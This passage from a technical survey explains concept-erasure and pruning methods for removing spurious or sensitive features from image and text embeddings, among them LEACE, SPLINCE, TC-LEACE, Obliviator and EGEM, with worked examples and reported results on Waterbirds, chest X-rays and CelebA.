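$$P\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)=0,\qquad P\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)=\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)$$

Their method, SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an early version of the paper), makes the smallest change that satisfies both. A solution exists as long as the concept and the task don't covary with the embedding along the same direction.

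In the two-axis example, suppose the covariance with the task label is $(1,1)$. Plain projection changes it to $(0,1)$ and LEACE changes it to $(0.5,1)$. SPLINCE maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,x_2)$, which keeps the covariance at $(1,1)$ but raises the mean squared change to 1.00.

However, all three edits leave only $x_2$, in different proportions. A probe with weights $(a,b)$ computes $b\,x_2$ after plain projection, $(0.5a+b)\,x_2$ after LEACE and $(a+b)\,x_2$ after SPLINCE. Training can produce any multiple of $x_2$ in each case, so it reaches the same best predictions. Holstege and colleagues proved this in general for linear models retrained without regularization. If two projections delete the same directions, an invertible linear map converts one set of edited embeddings into the other, and the retrained weights can compensate for that map.

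Regularization changes this because it penalizes large weights. The smallest sum of squared weights needed to compute the score $x_2$ is 1 after plain projection, 0.8 after LEACE and 0.5 after SPLINCE. A regularized probe can therefore use the remaining task information more easily after SPLINCE. In tests on biographies and toxic comments, regularized probes had higher worst-group accuracy after SPLINCE than after LEACE when the concept and task were strongly correlated.

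Holstege and colleagues also tested language models with a fixed last layer. They measured how much a profession's gender stereotype and its factual gender (as in "waitress") affected the odds of "he" over "she". In Llama 2 7B, LEACE reduced the stereotype effect from a factor of 3.59 to 0.85, and SPLINCE reduced it to 0.79. The factual effect fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve a fixed model's behaviour exactly. In Llama 3 8B, LEACE reduced the factual effect from 19.02 to 7.68, and SPLINCE reduced it to 13.43.

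If each team using a shared encoder trains its own unregularized probe, the choice between these edits doesn't affect the predictions, so it's better to work on estimating the difference of means. SPLINCE is worth considering when the task is known in advance and the classifier is fixed or regularized, but its guarantee doesn't cover tasks that nobody has labelled yet.

### What the guarantee leaves out

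Linear guardedness doesn't stop nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept. If a coordinate is −1 or 1 with equal probability for images with a ruler and always 0 for images without one, both groups have a mean of 0, but squaring the coordinate reveals the ruler. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors to 49.3%, a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. This matters for users who train neural networks on the embeddings, and for edits at an inner layer of the encoder, because the layers after it are nonlinear.

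The guarantee also holds only for the images used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained and tested on those images is certain to fail to detect the erased concept. An audit therefore needs held-out images and nonlinear predictors.

On new images, the remaining difference between the groups depends on how accurately the user estimated the means. In the earlier estimate for UrbanCars backgrounds, 50 images with the feature and 1,000 without it gave a cosine of 0.96 between the estimated and true directions. Plain projection would then leave nearly 30% of the true shift between the groups. If 500 images had the feature, it would leave about 12%. LEACE also requires an estimate of the full covariance matrix, which has nearly 300,000 distinct entries for a 768-dimensional embedding, so a few dozen labelled images aren't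 enough.

Rescaling the edited embeddings to length 1 can make the means differ again, because rescaling isn't linear. Anyone training probes on unit-length embeddings should therefore rescale before fitting the eraser, not afterwards.

### Nonlinear erasers

Early nonlinear methods used a kernel to map embeddings into a larger space of nonlinear features, then erased the concept linearly there. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) did this with the game used in RLACE. But such an edit protects only against linear predictors in that space, and *LEACE* notes that erasers fitted with one kernel don't generalize well to others.

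More recent methods try to match the whole distribution of embeddings across groups, not only the mean. LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), trains an orthogonal projection to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between the groups' distributions. This objective doesn't explicitly make the means equal, so one version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

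*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, which uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly smooth functions of the embedding covary with functions of the concept. With a suitable kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the concept are statistically independent. Obliviator trains a series of small encoders that reduce HSIC with the concept while keeping it high with the original embedding and, if available, the task labels.

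Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on three text datasets with gender or race as the concept. After the best earlier method, nonlinear classifiers still predicted the concept 8 to 14 points better than guessing. Obliviator brought them close to guessing, but it also removed a lot of useful information. When it had reduced gender accuracy on BERT embeddings of biographies to about 56%, profession accuracy was only about 56% without task labels and 61% with them. LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% in a separate experiment on the same kind of data, but it protects only against linear predictors.

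Those Obliviator figures come from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, whose own method kept about 74% profession accuracy at the same level of erasure. They train an encoder $e$ together with a decoder $d$ that also receives the concept label:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\bigl\lVert x_i-d(e(x_i),z_i)\bigr\rVert^2+\lambda\,\operatorname{HSIC}(e(x),z)$$

Because the decoder is already given the concept, the encoder can drop it without making reconstruction worse. The first term preserves everything else, and the second removes the concept. On embeddings from a Llama model, the method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but a classifier could still predict gender correctly 63% of the time.

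The encoder's output is no longer in the original embedding space, so CLIP's class prompts wouldn't work with it. Decoding every image with the same concept value, such as "no ruler", would return it to that space. If the encoder's output is truly independent of the concept, this decoding does not restore any information about the concept. However, the evidence for both Obliviator and this method comes mainly from text, and neither paper tests image embeddings.

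Changing the embeddings before erasure may also reduce the damage to other concepts. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much erasing one concept makes another harder to predict, then train a transformation that reduces this interference. Applying it before existing erasers raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.9 points and left about as much of the erased concept as without it.

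### Limits of perfect erasure

Perfect erasure means that the edited embedding $e(x)$ contains no information about the concept, linear or otherwise. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much of the original embedding can then survive:

$$I(e(x);x)\ \le\ H(x\mid z)$$

The left side is the information that the edited embedding retains about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the concept is known. The bound assumes a finite set of possible embeddings, with none shared between groups.

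Under these assumptions, the unavoidable loss is only the information in the concept label. This is 1 bit if a ruler appears in half of the images and 0.47 bits if it appears in 10% of them. This bound alone therefore doesn't explain the large drops in accuracy with Obliviator. But the bound can't be reached for some datasets. Simai and colleagues prove that their method would reach it if everything else in the embedding were independent of the concept and training achieved perfect reconstruction and perfect independence. They don't prove that training achieves either one.

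*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the embedding, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, an embedding could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find what to remove.

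## Erasure when the spurious feature is correlated with the task

A spurious feature does harm only when it correlates with the label, because otherwise it does little to improve a classifier's predictions. But the same correlation makes the feature hard to erase, because the difference between the mean embeddings of examples with and without the feature then contains part of the task signal.

In the earlier two-axis example (bird type, then background), this difference was (0.9, 1.6) when 95% of each kind of bird appeared on its usual background. LEACE fitted to these embeddings sets the background coordinate to zero, but also changes the bird coordinate from 0.5 to 0.05 for a waterbird on water and from 0.5 to 0.95 for a waterbird on land. Landbirds end up at −0.05 on land and −0.95 on water. The average embedding is now zero for both backgrounds, so the edit satisfies linear guardedness.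 However, photographs of birds on their usual backgrounds have almost no margin left, and a little noise would cause many of them to be misclassified.

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) found that after INLP, RLACE or LEACE, a network fine-tuned on Waterbirds did much worse on common groups, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. Worst-group accuracy also fell as the correlation in the training data grew stronger.

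### How a probe for the feature picks up the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier trained to detect the background can also use the bird, even when the background alone is enough to tell water from land. They assume ideal conditions, in which some coordinates carry only the concept (here, the background), the others carry only the task (the bird), and the concept coordinates perfectly separate the concept's two values.

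Their proof concerns the max-margin classifier, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Unregularized logistic regression converges to this classifier on separable data. If the task coordinates also happen to separate the examples nearest the boundary, giving those coordinates some weight moves the boundary further from these examples. The other examples are far enough away that the boundary can move somewhat closer to them without reducing the margin.

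Take four photographs, again with bird type first and background second. The common ones have faint backgrounds, (1, 1) for a waterbird on water and (−1, −1) for a landbird on land. The rare ones have strong backgrounds, (1, −3) for a waterbird on land and (−1, 3) for a landbird on water. A classifier that detects water from the background alone gets all four right with a margin of 1. Giving bird type equal weight also gets all four right and raises the margin to 1.41, so training settles on a direction 45 degrees from the background axis. Projecting that direction out changes an embedding $(a, b)$ to

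$$\left(\frac{a-b}{2},\ \frac{b-a}{2}\right)$$

Before the edit, a bird classifier that used only the first coordinate classified all four photographs correctly. After the edit, its score is half the difference between bird type and background, so the edit has made it depend on the background. Both common photographs now score zero. A second round of INLP would delete what is left.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this damage is general under their assumptions. The first round of INLP either mixes the task and concept features or damages the task features alone, and later rounds can't undo it. Each further round usually shortens the embeddings, and enough rounds can remove everything.

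They tested this with classifiers that couldn't have learned to use the concept, because it had only one value in the training data. Erasing the concept should leave such a classifier unchanged. But in a synthetic text task, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, and it fell faster when the concept and the task label were more strongly correlated in the data used to fit INLP. The same happened on MultiNLI, except when the concept and the task label were uncorrelated. The task there was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. In two sets of tweets, with author gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the concept and the task label were correlated.

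Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy drops doesn't solve the problem. In one synthetic test, the concept was sentence length, which matched the task label in 80% of examples. When accuracy began to drop, changing the length of a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP.

These tests used text, a fixed task classifier and many rounds of INLP. LEACE deletes only one direction for a binary concept, so it can't remove all the information in an embedding, but the two-axis example shows that removing one badly chosen direction is enough to do harm. Kumar and colleagues also found that training an encoder against a concept classifier failed to remove the concept fully, so the difficulty also arises when removal is attempted during training.

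One remedy is to estimate the task and concept directions together. Holstege and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each and require the weights of the two regressions to be perpendicular. They count a direction as spurious only if it predicts the concept better than chance and better than it predicts the task. This method did better than INLP, RLACE and LEACE on Waterbirds and CelebA, though it too lost accuracy when the correlation was strong. It relies on the embedding having perpendicular directions for the task and the concept.

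### Inferring an attribute from the label or from the embedding

He and colleagues study the same conflict as a privacy problem. A hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain air from around the lung. The tube is also a well-known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers because it treats the condition they are meant to detect.

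Someone could infer the presence of a tube in two ways. Knowing the diagnosis is enough to make a good guess, which He and colleagues call imputation. The embedding may also help distinguish between patients with the same diagnosis who do and don't have a tube, which they call conditional leakage. Erasing the embedding can't prevent imputation by someone who already knows the diagnosis.

Let $y$ be 1 for pneumothorax and $z$ be 1 for a tube. The strength of the association is

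$$\beta = \Pr(y=1\mid z=1)-\Pr(y=1\mid z=0)$$

He and colleagues measure prediction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|\beta|$. In their dataset, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so $\beta$ is 0.77 and this AUROC is 0.886.

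The covariance that LEACE sets to zero splits along the same lines. Let $p$ be the share of images with a tube, $q$ the share with a pneumothorax, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the mean embeddings with and without a pneumothorax. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the covariances between embedding and tube within these two groups. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)=\underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1}_{\text{within diagnosis}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)\,\beta\,(m_1-m_0)}_{\text{through the diagnosis}}$$

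The second part points along the difference that a linear pneumothorax classifier needs. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives the same split for the difference of means, which in the bird example is

$$(0.9,\ 1.6)=(0,\ 0.30)+0.9\times(1,\ 1.44)$$

Only the first term compares backgrounds for the same kind of bird. The second term is the average difference between waterbirds and landbirds, multiplied by $\beta = 0.9$. It accounts for all of the damage to the bird coordinate. It also accounts for most of the background difference, because waterbirds are usually on water.

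### Why global and within-label guardedness conflict

Global guardedness, which LEACE enforces, requires every linear score to have the same average for patients with and without a tube. Within-label guardedness requires this separately among patients with a pneumothorax and among patients without one. He and colleagues prove that the two conditions can't both hold if the embedding still carries a linear signal for the task and $\beta$ isn't zero.

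Suppose within-label guardedness holds. The average of any linear score then depends only on the diagnosis, say $g_1$ with a pneumothorax and $g_0$ without. The images with a tube are a mixture of the two diagnoses, and so are the images without one, so their averages are

$$g_0+\Pr(y=1\mid z=1)(g_1-g_0)\quad\text{and}\quad g_0+\Pr(y=1\mid z=0)(g_1-g_0)$$

The difference between them is $\beta(g_1-g_0)$. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, and since $\beta$ isn't zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$. Every linear score then has the same average for both diagnoses.

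An informative linear score can therefore satisfy global guardedness only by treating the same diagnosis differently depending on the tube. Take a score that averages 1 with a pneumothorax and 0 without, whether or not there is a tube. If the gap between the diagnoses stays at 1 in both groups, global guardedness lowers the score of every image with a tube by 0.77 relative to the others:

| Image | Score that ignores the tube | Score under global guardedness |
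|---|---|---|
| Neither pneumothorax nor tube | 0 | 0 |
| Tube only | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax only | 1 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax and tube | 1 | 0.23 |

The scores in the last column average 0.11 with and without a tube. The classifier still depends on the tube, but now uses it as evidence against a pneumothorax.

Changing the eraser doesn't avoid the conflict. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the task, so it must keep some linear signal for the tube within at least one diagnosis. A nonlinear eraser that made the whole embedding independent of the tube would have the same problem, because any information it kept about the diagnosis would reveal something about the tube to a person who knows the diagnosis. Simai and colleagues also note that erasure and preservation can't both be perfect when the content to keep is entangled with the concept being erased.

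### The chest-tube test

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 show a pneumothorax and 1,423 show a chest tube, including 1,253 that show both. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays without labels. The test images came from different patients than the images used to fit the eraser.

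They also tested their own method, TC-LEACE, explained in the next part. All values are AUROCs. "Clear" means no pneumothorax and no tube. The predictors in the last two rows also receive the diagnosis as input.

| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax without tube against clear, linear probe | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
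| Pneumothorax with tube against clear, linear probe | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, best predictor | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, linear predictor | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE reduced the linear probe's performance by 0.176 but the neural network's by only 0.021. Most of the task information was therefore still in the embedding, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. About 73% of the linear probe's drop came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. As expected from the proof, a pneumothorax with a tube became much harder to detect than one without, whereas it had been easier to detect on the unedited embeddings.

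The tube remained detectable after LEACE. Within diagnosis groups, the embedding still predicted it with an AUROC of 0.771, so the embedding contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. This was true even though the best predictor using the embedding alone reached only 0.804 overall, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis. Pont and Garth found something similar in text. On a set of biographies, most erasers that met a limit on how well a linear probe could predict the concept overall still left it highly predictable within task classes.

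A user can estimate the cost of LEACE from the unedited embeddings. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the gap between diagnoses is the same with and without a tube, the AUROC for pneumothorax with a tube against clear images becomes

$$\Phi\bigl((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\bigr)$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC among images with the same tube status, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $A = 0.886$ and $\beta = 0.77$, the formula gives 0.61, which matches the measured value because two errors cancel. The formula ignores the damage LEACE did within groups, but it assumes that guardedness holds fully on new patients. The full calculation by He and colleagues, which allows for different gaps, put the loss from pairs with different tube status at 0.146, compared with a measured loss of 0.128.

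### Erasing within each label

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) removes only the within-diagnosis part of the covariance. To estimate $c_0$ and $c_1$, it needs images labelled for both the task and the attribute. It then works like LEACE, but projects out the whitened $c_0$ and $c_1$ instead of the overall difference of means, so it deletes at most two directions.

Among linear edits that set both covariances to zero, this one changes the embeddings least. It applies the same map to every image, so new images need no labels. In the bird example, it turns every waterbird into (0.5, 0.72) and every landbird into (−0.5, −0.72), whatever the background. The second coordinate now contains only what bird type predicts about the background.

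On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. The best predictor of the tube within diagnosis groups did about as well after TC-LEACE as after LEACE (0.767 and 0.771). With the general-purpose encoder DINOv2 and with BiomedCLIP, TC-LEACE also removed about three quarters of the linear loss, and within-diagnosis leakage was 0.02 to 0.03 higher than after LEACE, within the margin He and colleagues had set in advance. Neither eraser gave much protection against neural networks.

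The linear guarantee is also weak on new patients. He and colleagues had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax from which to estimate $c_0$ in 768 dimensions. Among new patients without a pneumothorax, a linear predictor detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. When they instead fitted the erasers to the same embeddings they were releasing, the AUROC was 0.502 after TC-LEACE and 0.564 after LEACE. Sampling error therefore explains nearly all of the tube signal that remained in this group after TC-LEACE, but only part of what remained after LEACE.

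### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

To test how the result depends on the strength of the association, He and colleagues repeated the test on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the task and erasing the other. The size of $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

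After LEACE, the erased attribute was still easy to detect among images with the same task label, with average AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.900. If leakage is measured as AUROC above 0.5, 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage remained. Neural networks detected most of this leakage, while a linear predictor that knew the task label reached an AUROC of only 0.579 with CLIP.

The benefit of TC-LEACE depended on $\beta$. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, where the average $\beta$ was 0.226, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear probe's loss on images that differed in the erased attribute. In the middle third it made almost no difference. In the weakest third it was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one.

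Before the main experiment, He and colleagues hypothesized that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all the pairs. This hypothesis failed because the p-values for the four encoders, originally 0.014 to 0.039, rose to between 0.056 and 0.109 after correction for twelve tests. A second hypothesis, that TC-LEACE wouldn't raise within-label leakage by more than the preset margin, held for all four encoders. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes mainly from strongly associated pairs, and only the chest-tube test uses a realistic sensitive attribute.

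### Post-hoc orthogonalization

An earlier method for medical embeddings uses the attribute labels of every image, including new ones. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, predict each coordinate of the embedding from the patient's age, sex and race by linear regression and keep only the residual. With one image's embedding in each row of $E$ and the same patient's attributes in each row of $Z$, the edited embeddings are

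$$\tilde E=E-Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top E$$

This resembles the projection used with text prompts, but it works across images rather than within one embedding. If the attribute is yes-or-no and the regression includes a constant term, it subtracts each group's mean embedding from each image embedding in that group.

On embeddings from Google's chest X-ray model, the AUROC of a linear classifier for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. The average AUROC for the medical findings fell only from 0.789 to 0.778, and with another encoder and dataset it rose slightly. These averages hide some larger changes. With the Google model, the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier caught fell from 35% to 17%. Weber and colleagues tested only linear predictors and acknowledge that extending the method to nonlinear effects isn't simple. (The work appeared again in 2025 under the title *Preventing Sensitive Information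 Leakage via Post-Hoc Orthogonalization*.)

When He and colleagues applied the method to chest tubes, it made the tubes easier to detect within diagnosis groups. A neural network's AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 with DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

The split of the covariance explains why. The difference between the group means includes 0.77 times the average shift between patients with and without a pneumothorax. Subtracting the means therefore moves every image with a tube away from the pneumothorax side, even if the patient has no pneumothorax, and this displacement is a new sign of the tube. LEACE computes its output from the embedding alone, so it can't add information about the tube. Orthogonalization also takes the true tube label as an input, so it can write the label into the embedding even when the tube is barely visible in the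 image.

### Hiding a feature and not relying on it

He et al. want to stop people who receive the embeddings from learning about a patient's treatment, whereas someone correcting a spurious feature wants a pneumothorax classifier that doesn't use the tube. A classifier can ignore a feature that is still in the embedding, so leakage alone doesn't show that the classifier relies on it. Even a perfect pneumothorax classifier that used only the lung would predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, because pneumothorax and the tube occur together.

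The linear probe's pneumothorax score predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.909 on the unedited embeddings. That is above 0.886, so the score carried some information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. TC-LEACE lowered the AUROC to 0.835 and LEACE lowered it to 0.569. LEACE did this by lowering the scores of patients who had both a pneumothorax and a tube, which is a warning sign for a diagnostic classifier, although the lower AUROC may look better for privacy.

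TC-LEACE keeps the association that runs through the label, so it is unsuitable for hiding the tube from someone who doesn't know the diagnosis. Its within-label condition is better suited to correcting a spurious feature. It requires waterbirds on land to have the same average linear score as waterbirds on water, and a difference between those groups' scores lowers worst-group accuracy.

But equal averages don't guarantee better predictions. A pneumothorax without a tube is the dangerous case for a classifier that relies on tubes, because the patient may still need treatment. After TC-LEACE, the linear probe's AUROC for distinguishing these patients from clear ones fell from 0.886 to 0.854. He et al. measured AUROC rather than worst-group accuracy, so their results don't establish that the edit makes a shortcut-prone classifier safer.

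The within-label approach also needs examples of every combination of label and feature. If every pneumothorax image had a tube and no other image did, images with the same diagnosis would never differ in whether they had a tube, so the direction could not be estimated within a diagnosis. The remaining option would be to estimate the direction from artificial pairs of images that differ only in the tube.

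## Pruning features that explanations show to be spurious

Concept erasure needs images labelled for the spurious feature, so someone has to know about the feature first. Explanations of a model's behaviour can reveal features that nobody thought to label and help find the encoder units that carry them. Pruning then deletes or weakens those units. A related method prunes every unit that has low activation on trusted images, in case some carry flaws that nobody has found.

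### Attribution for one image and for two

Attribution divides a model's output score among the parts of its input. One common technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards through the network from the score. At each layer, it splits a unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The shares that reach the input form a heatmap over the pixels.

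An encoder has no class score to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a version that explains the similarity between two images. The similarity is the dot product of their embeddings, which is a sum over coordinates. BiLRP computes a heatmap for every coordinate of each embedding and multiplies the heatmaps together:

$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes\text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

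Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is coordinate $k$ of the embedding, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one heatmap by every entry of the other. Suppose one coordinate equals 1 for each of two photographs of garbage trucks, and a logo accounts for 0.8 of it in the first photograph and 0.7 in the second. The pair of logos then accounts for 0.56 of that coordinate's contribution to the similarity, and the pair of trucks accounts for 0.06. The rest comes from pairing a logo with a truck. This calculation needs no class labels or classifier, so it can expose a flaw before anyone builds on the encoder.

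### Removing the text maps from CLIP

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find that CLIP relies on the garbage-truck logo. They tested a classifier for ImageNet's eight kinds of truck on 50 images of each kind. With the logo on every test image, 55.1% of the CLIP-based classifier's errors were other vehicles misclassified as garbage trucks. With the other encoders, the share was below 15%.

To repair the encoder, they edited an early layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 version. The layer's output consists of feature maps, each of which records where in the image a particular pattern appears. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the maps that responded most strongly to text, and varied how many they removed:

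| Feature maps removed | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps recovered all the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on the unaltered images. Removing 20 made the classifier equally accurate with and without the logo, but also removed something the classifier needed to tell trucks apart. Removing five or ten gave nearly the same result, so the number of maps isn't critical.

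These figures come from the 2024 preprint of the paper, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The preprint is inconsistent about unedited CLIP's result on unaltered images, giving 86.6% in the supplement's text but 85.0% in both tables.

Removing a map projects out that unit's own axis, so no direction needs to be estimated. But this works only if the spurious feature is confined to a few units that encode little else. Text may be a favourable case in an early layer, where the sharp strokes of letters probably look unlike most other content. Deeper layers are more complicated. *From What to How* used attribution to examine CLIP's internal components and found hundreds of surprising ones, including some linked to the look of writing and others to dataset artifacts.

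The evidence for this repair is also narrow. It covers one logo, one encoder and one task with 400 test images, so the gain from 80.5% to 85.0% amounts to 18 images. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP attended to people's faces in photographs of fish, but they didn't test the edited encoder on the fish task. They also didn't test it on a task that requires reading, such as recognizing a shop from its sign, where removing the text maps could do the most harm.

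They diagnosed the fault in PubMedCLIP, the X-ray encoder, but did not repair it. That repair looks harder because the COVID-19 classifier used some annotations as evidence for the disease and others, in the upper right corner, as evidence against it. Removing text would therefore also remove a cue that helped the classifier recognize the negative scans from the NIH, and its overall accuracy might well fall. The scans also clustered more by source than by diagnosis in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, and text may not be the only difference between the sources.

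In the same paper, Kauffmann and colleagues also repaired models that detect manufacturing defects. Explanations showed that a simple detector relied partly on fine, noise-like detail, which disappears when a better resizing algorithm smooths the images. They put a blur filter in front of the detector before training. When the resizing algorithm changed, the detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed defects and false alarms, was 0.93 with the filter and 0.80 without it. PatchCore, a detector that uses features from a pretrained network, improved from 0.85 to 0.96.

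### Pruning for flaws that nobody has found

Both repairs depended on someone seeing the flaw in an explanation, which can't happen if the images being explained don't contain the spurious feature. A user who downloads a model and checks it on a few hundred clean photographs may see only sensible heatmaps, even if the model learned in training to classify images with a copyright tag as horses.

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) addresses this case with explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM). EGEM is designed to preserve the model's behavior on images whose explanations the user has accepted and to make the model less sensitive to everything else.

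Let $a$ be a unit's activation, $w$ the weight that connects it to a unit in the next layer, and $d$ a measure of how strongly that next unit affects the output. Attribution methods such as LRP assign the connection a contribution of roughly $a\,w\,d$. EGEM chooses a new weight that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a\,w\,d-a\,w_{\text{old}}\,d)^2\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w\,d)^2\bigr]$$

The averages run over the clean images. The first term keeps the contributions on those images close to their original values. The second term penalizes the connection's sensitivity to the unit. It doesn't contain $a$, so it applies even to a unit that is never active on the clean images.

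If $a$ and $d$ are independent, the average of $d^2$ is a common factor and drops out. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero leaves

$$w=c\,w_{\text{old}},\qquad c=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\lambda}$$

The factor $c$ is the same for all of a unit's outgoing connections, so the user can multiply the unit's activation by $c$ instead of changing the weights. No training is necessary. In a convolutional layer, each feature map gets a single factor.

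For $\lambda = 0.1$, the factors look like this:

| Unit's behaviour on clean images | $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Active at a typical strength of 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Active at strength 1 on 2% of images, otherwise silent | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Nearly silent | 0.001 | 0.01 |

If the nearly inactive unit detects copyright tags and a tagged photograph raises its activation to 5, the unit will now pass on only 0.05. The active unit keeps 91% of its effect.

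Despite the method's name, its final formula uses only activation strengths. The explanations matter earlier, when the user decides which images are clean. A mistake there can make the method fail, because a spurious feature that often appears in the supposedly clean images will look like an active, useful one. For the same reason, exposure minimization can't fix a problem like the one in Waterbirds, where every photograph has a background.

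### Why principal components help

A single unit often responds to both valid and spurious features. Suppose two units always rise and fall together on clean images, each with a variance of 1, while a copyright tag raises the first and lowers the second. Because both units are active on clean data, EGEM scales each by 0.91, which leaves 91% of the tag's effect.

PCA-EGEM, the second version of the method, applies the factors to principal components instead. These are the perpendicular directions $U_k$ along which the clean activations vary, ordered by variance. With $\bar a$ as the mean activation, it computes

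$$h_k=U_k^\top(a-\bar a),\qquad a\leftarrow\bar a+\sum_k c_k\,h_k\,U_k$$

where $c_k$ uses the average of $h_k^2$ in place of that of $a^2$. In the example, the direction in which the units move together has variance 2 and a factor of 0.95. The direction in which they move apart has variance 0 and a factor of 0. The edit therefore removes the tag's effect completely and leaves the clean images almost unchanged.

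This is the same formula as the simplest filter in Zheng's SPOT, and it has the same weakness with backgrounds. PCA-EGEM avoids that weakness only when the spurious feature is missing from the images used to compute the components.

Linhardt and colleagues compared the unit-by-unit version with PCA-EGEM on handwritten digits with four kinds of artifact. The unit-by-unit version worked when the artifact was a few added pixels, which changed only a small number of units, but lost accuracy when it was blur, a colour shift or a missing lower half. PCA-EGEM kept high accuracy with all four.

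### Testing with the artifact on none or all of the images

The main experiments simulate a user who has a flawed model and only clean data. Linhardt and colleagues used networks that had learned an artifact in training, and computed the pruning factors from 700 clean, correctly classified images per class, repeating some if there were fewer. They then measured accuracy on test images without the artifact, and again with the artifact on every image of every class.

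| Task | Artifact | How common it was in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten digits (MNIST) | Three pixels in a corner | 70% of the eights |
| Eight skin-lesion diagnoses (ISIC 2019) | Coloured patch | 1.5% of the ordinary moles |
| Carton against crate, envelope or packet (ImageNet) | Watermark and web address | 43.8% of the cartons |
| Mountain bike against tandem (ImageNet) | Grey frame | 2.8% of the mountain bikes |

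The two sets of test images differ only in the artifact, so the artifact must cause any gap between the two accuracies. Accuracy at other artifact rates can be interpolated, so if a tenth of the images have the artifact, accuracy falls by a tenth of the gap. A watermark on a carton still pushes the model toward the right answer, so a test with watermarks only on the other class would be harsher.

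The comparison included retraining only the last layer and fine-tuning the whole network, both on the same clean images. Methods that remove a detected artifact would have left the model unchanged because they had nothing to detect here.

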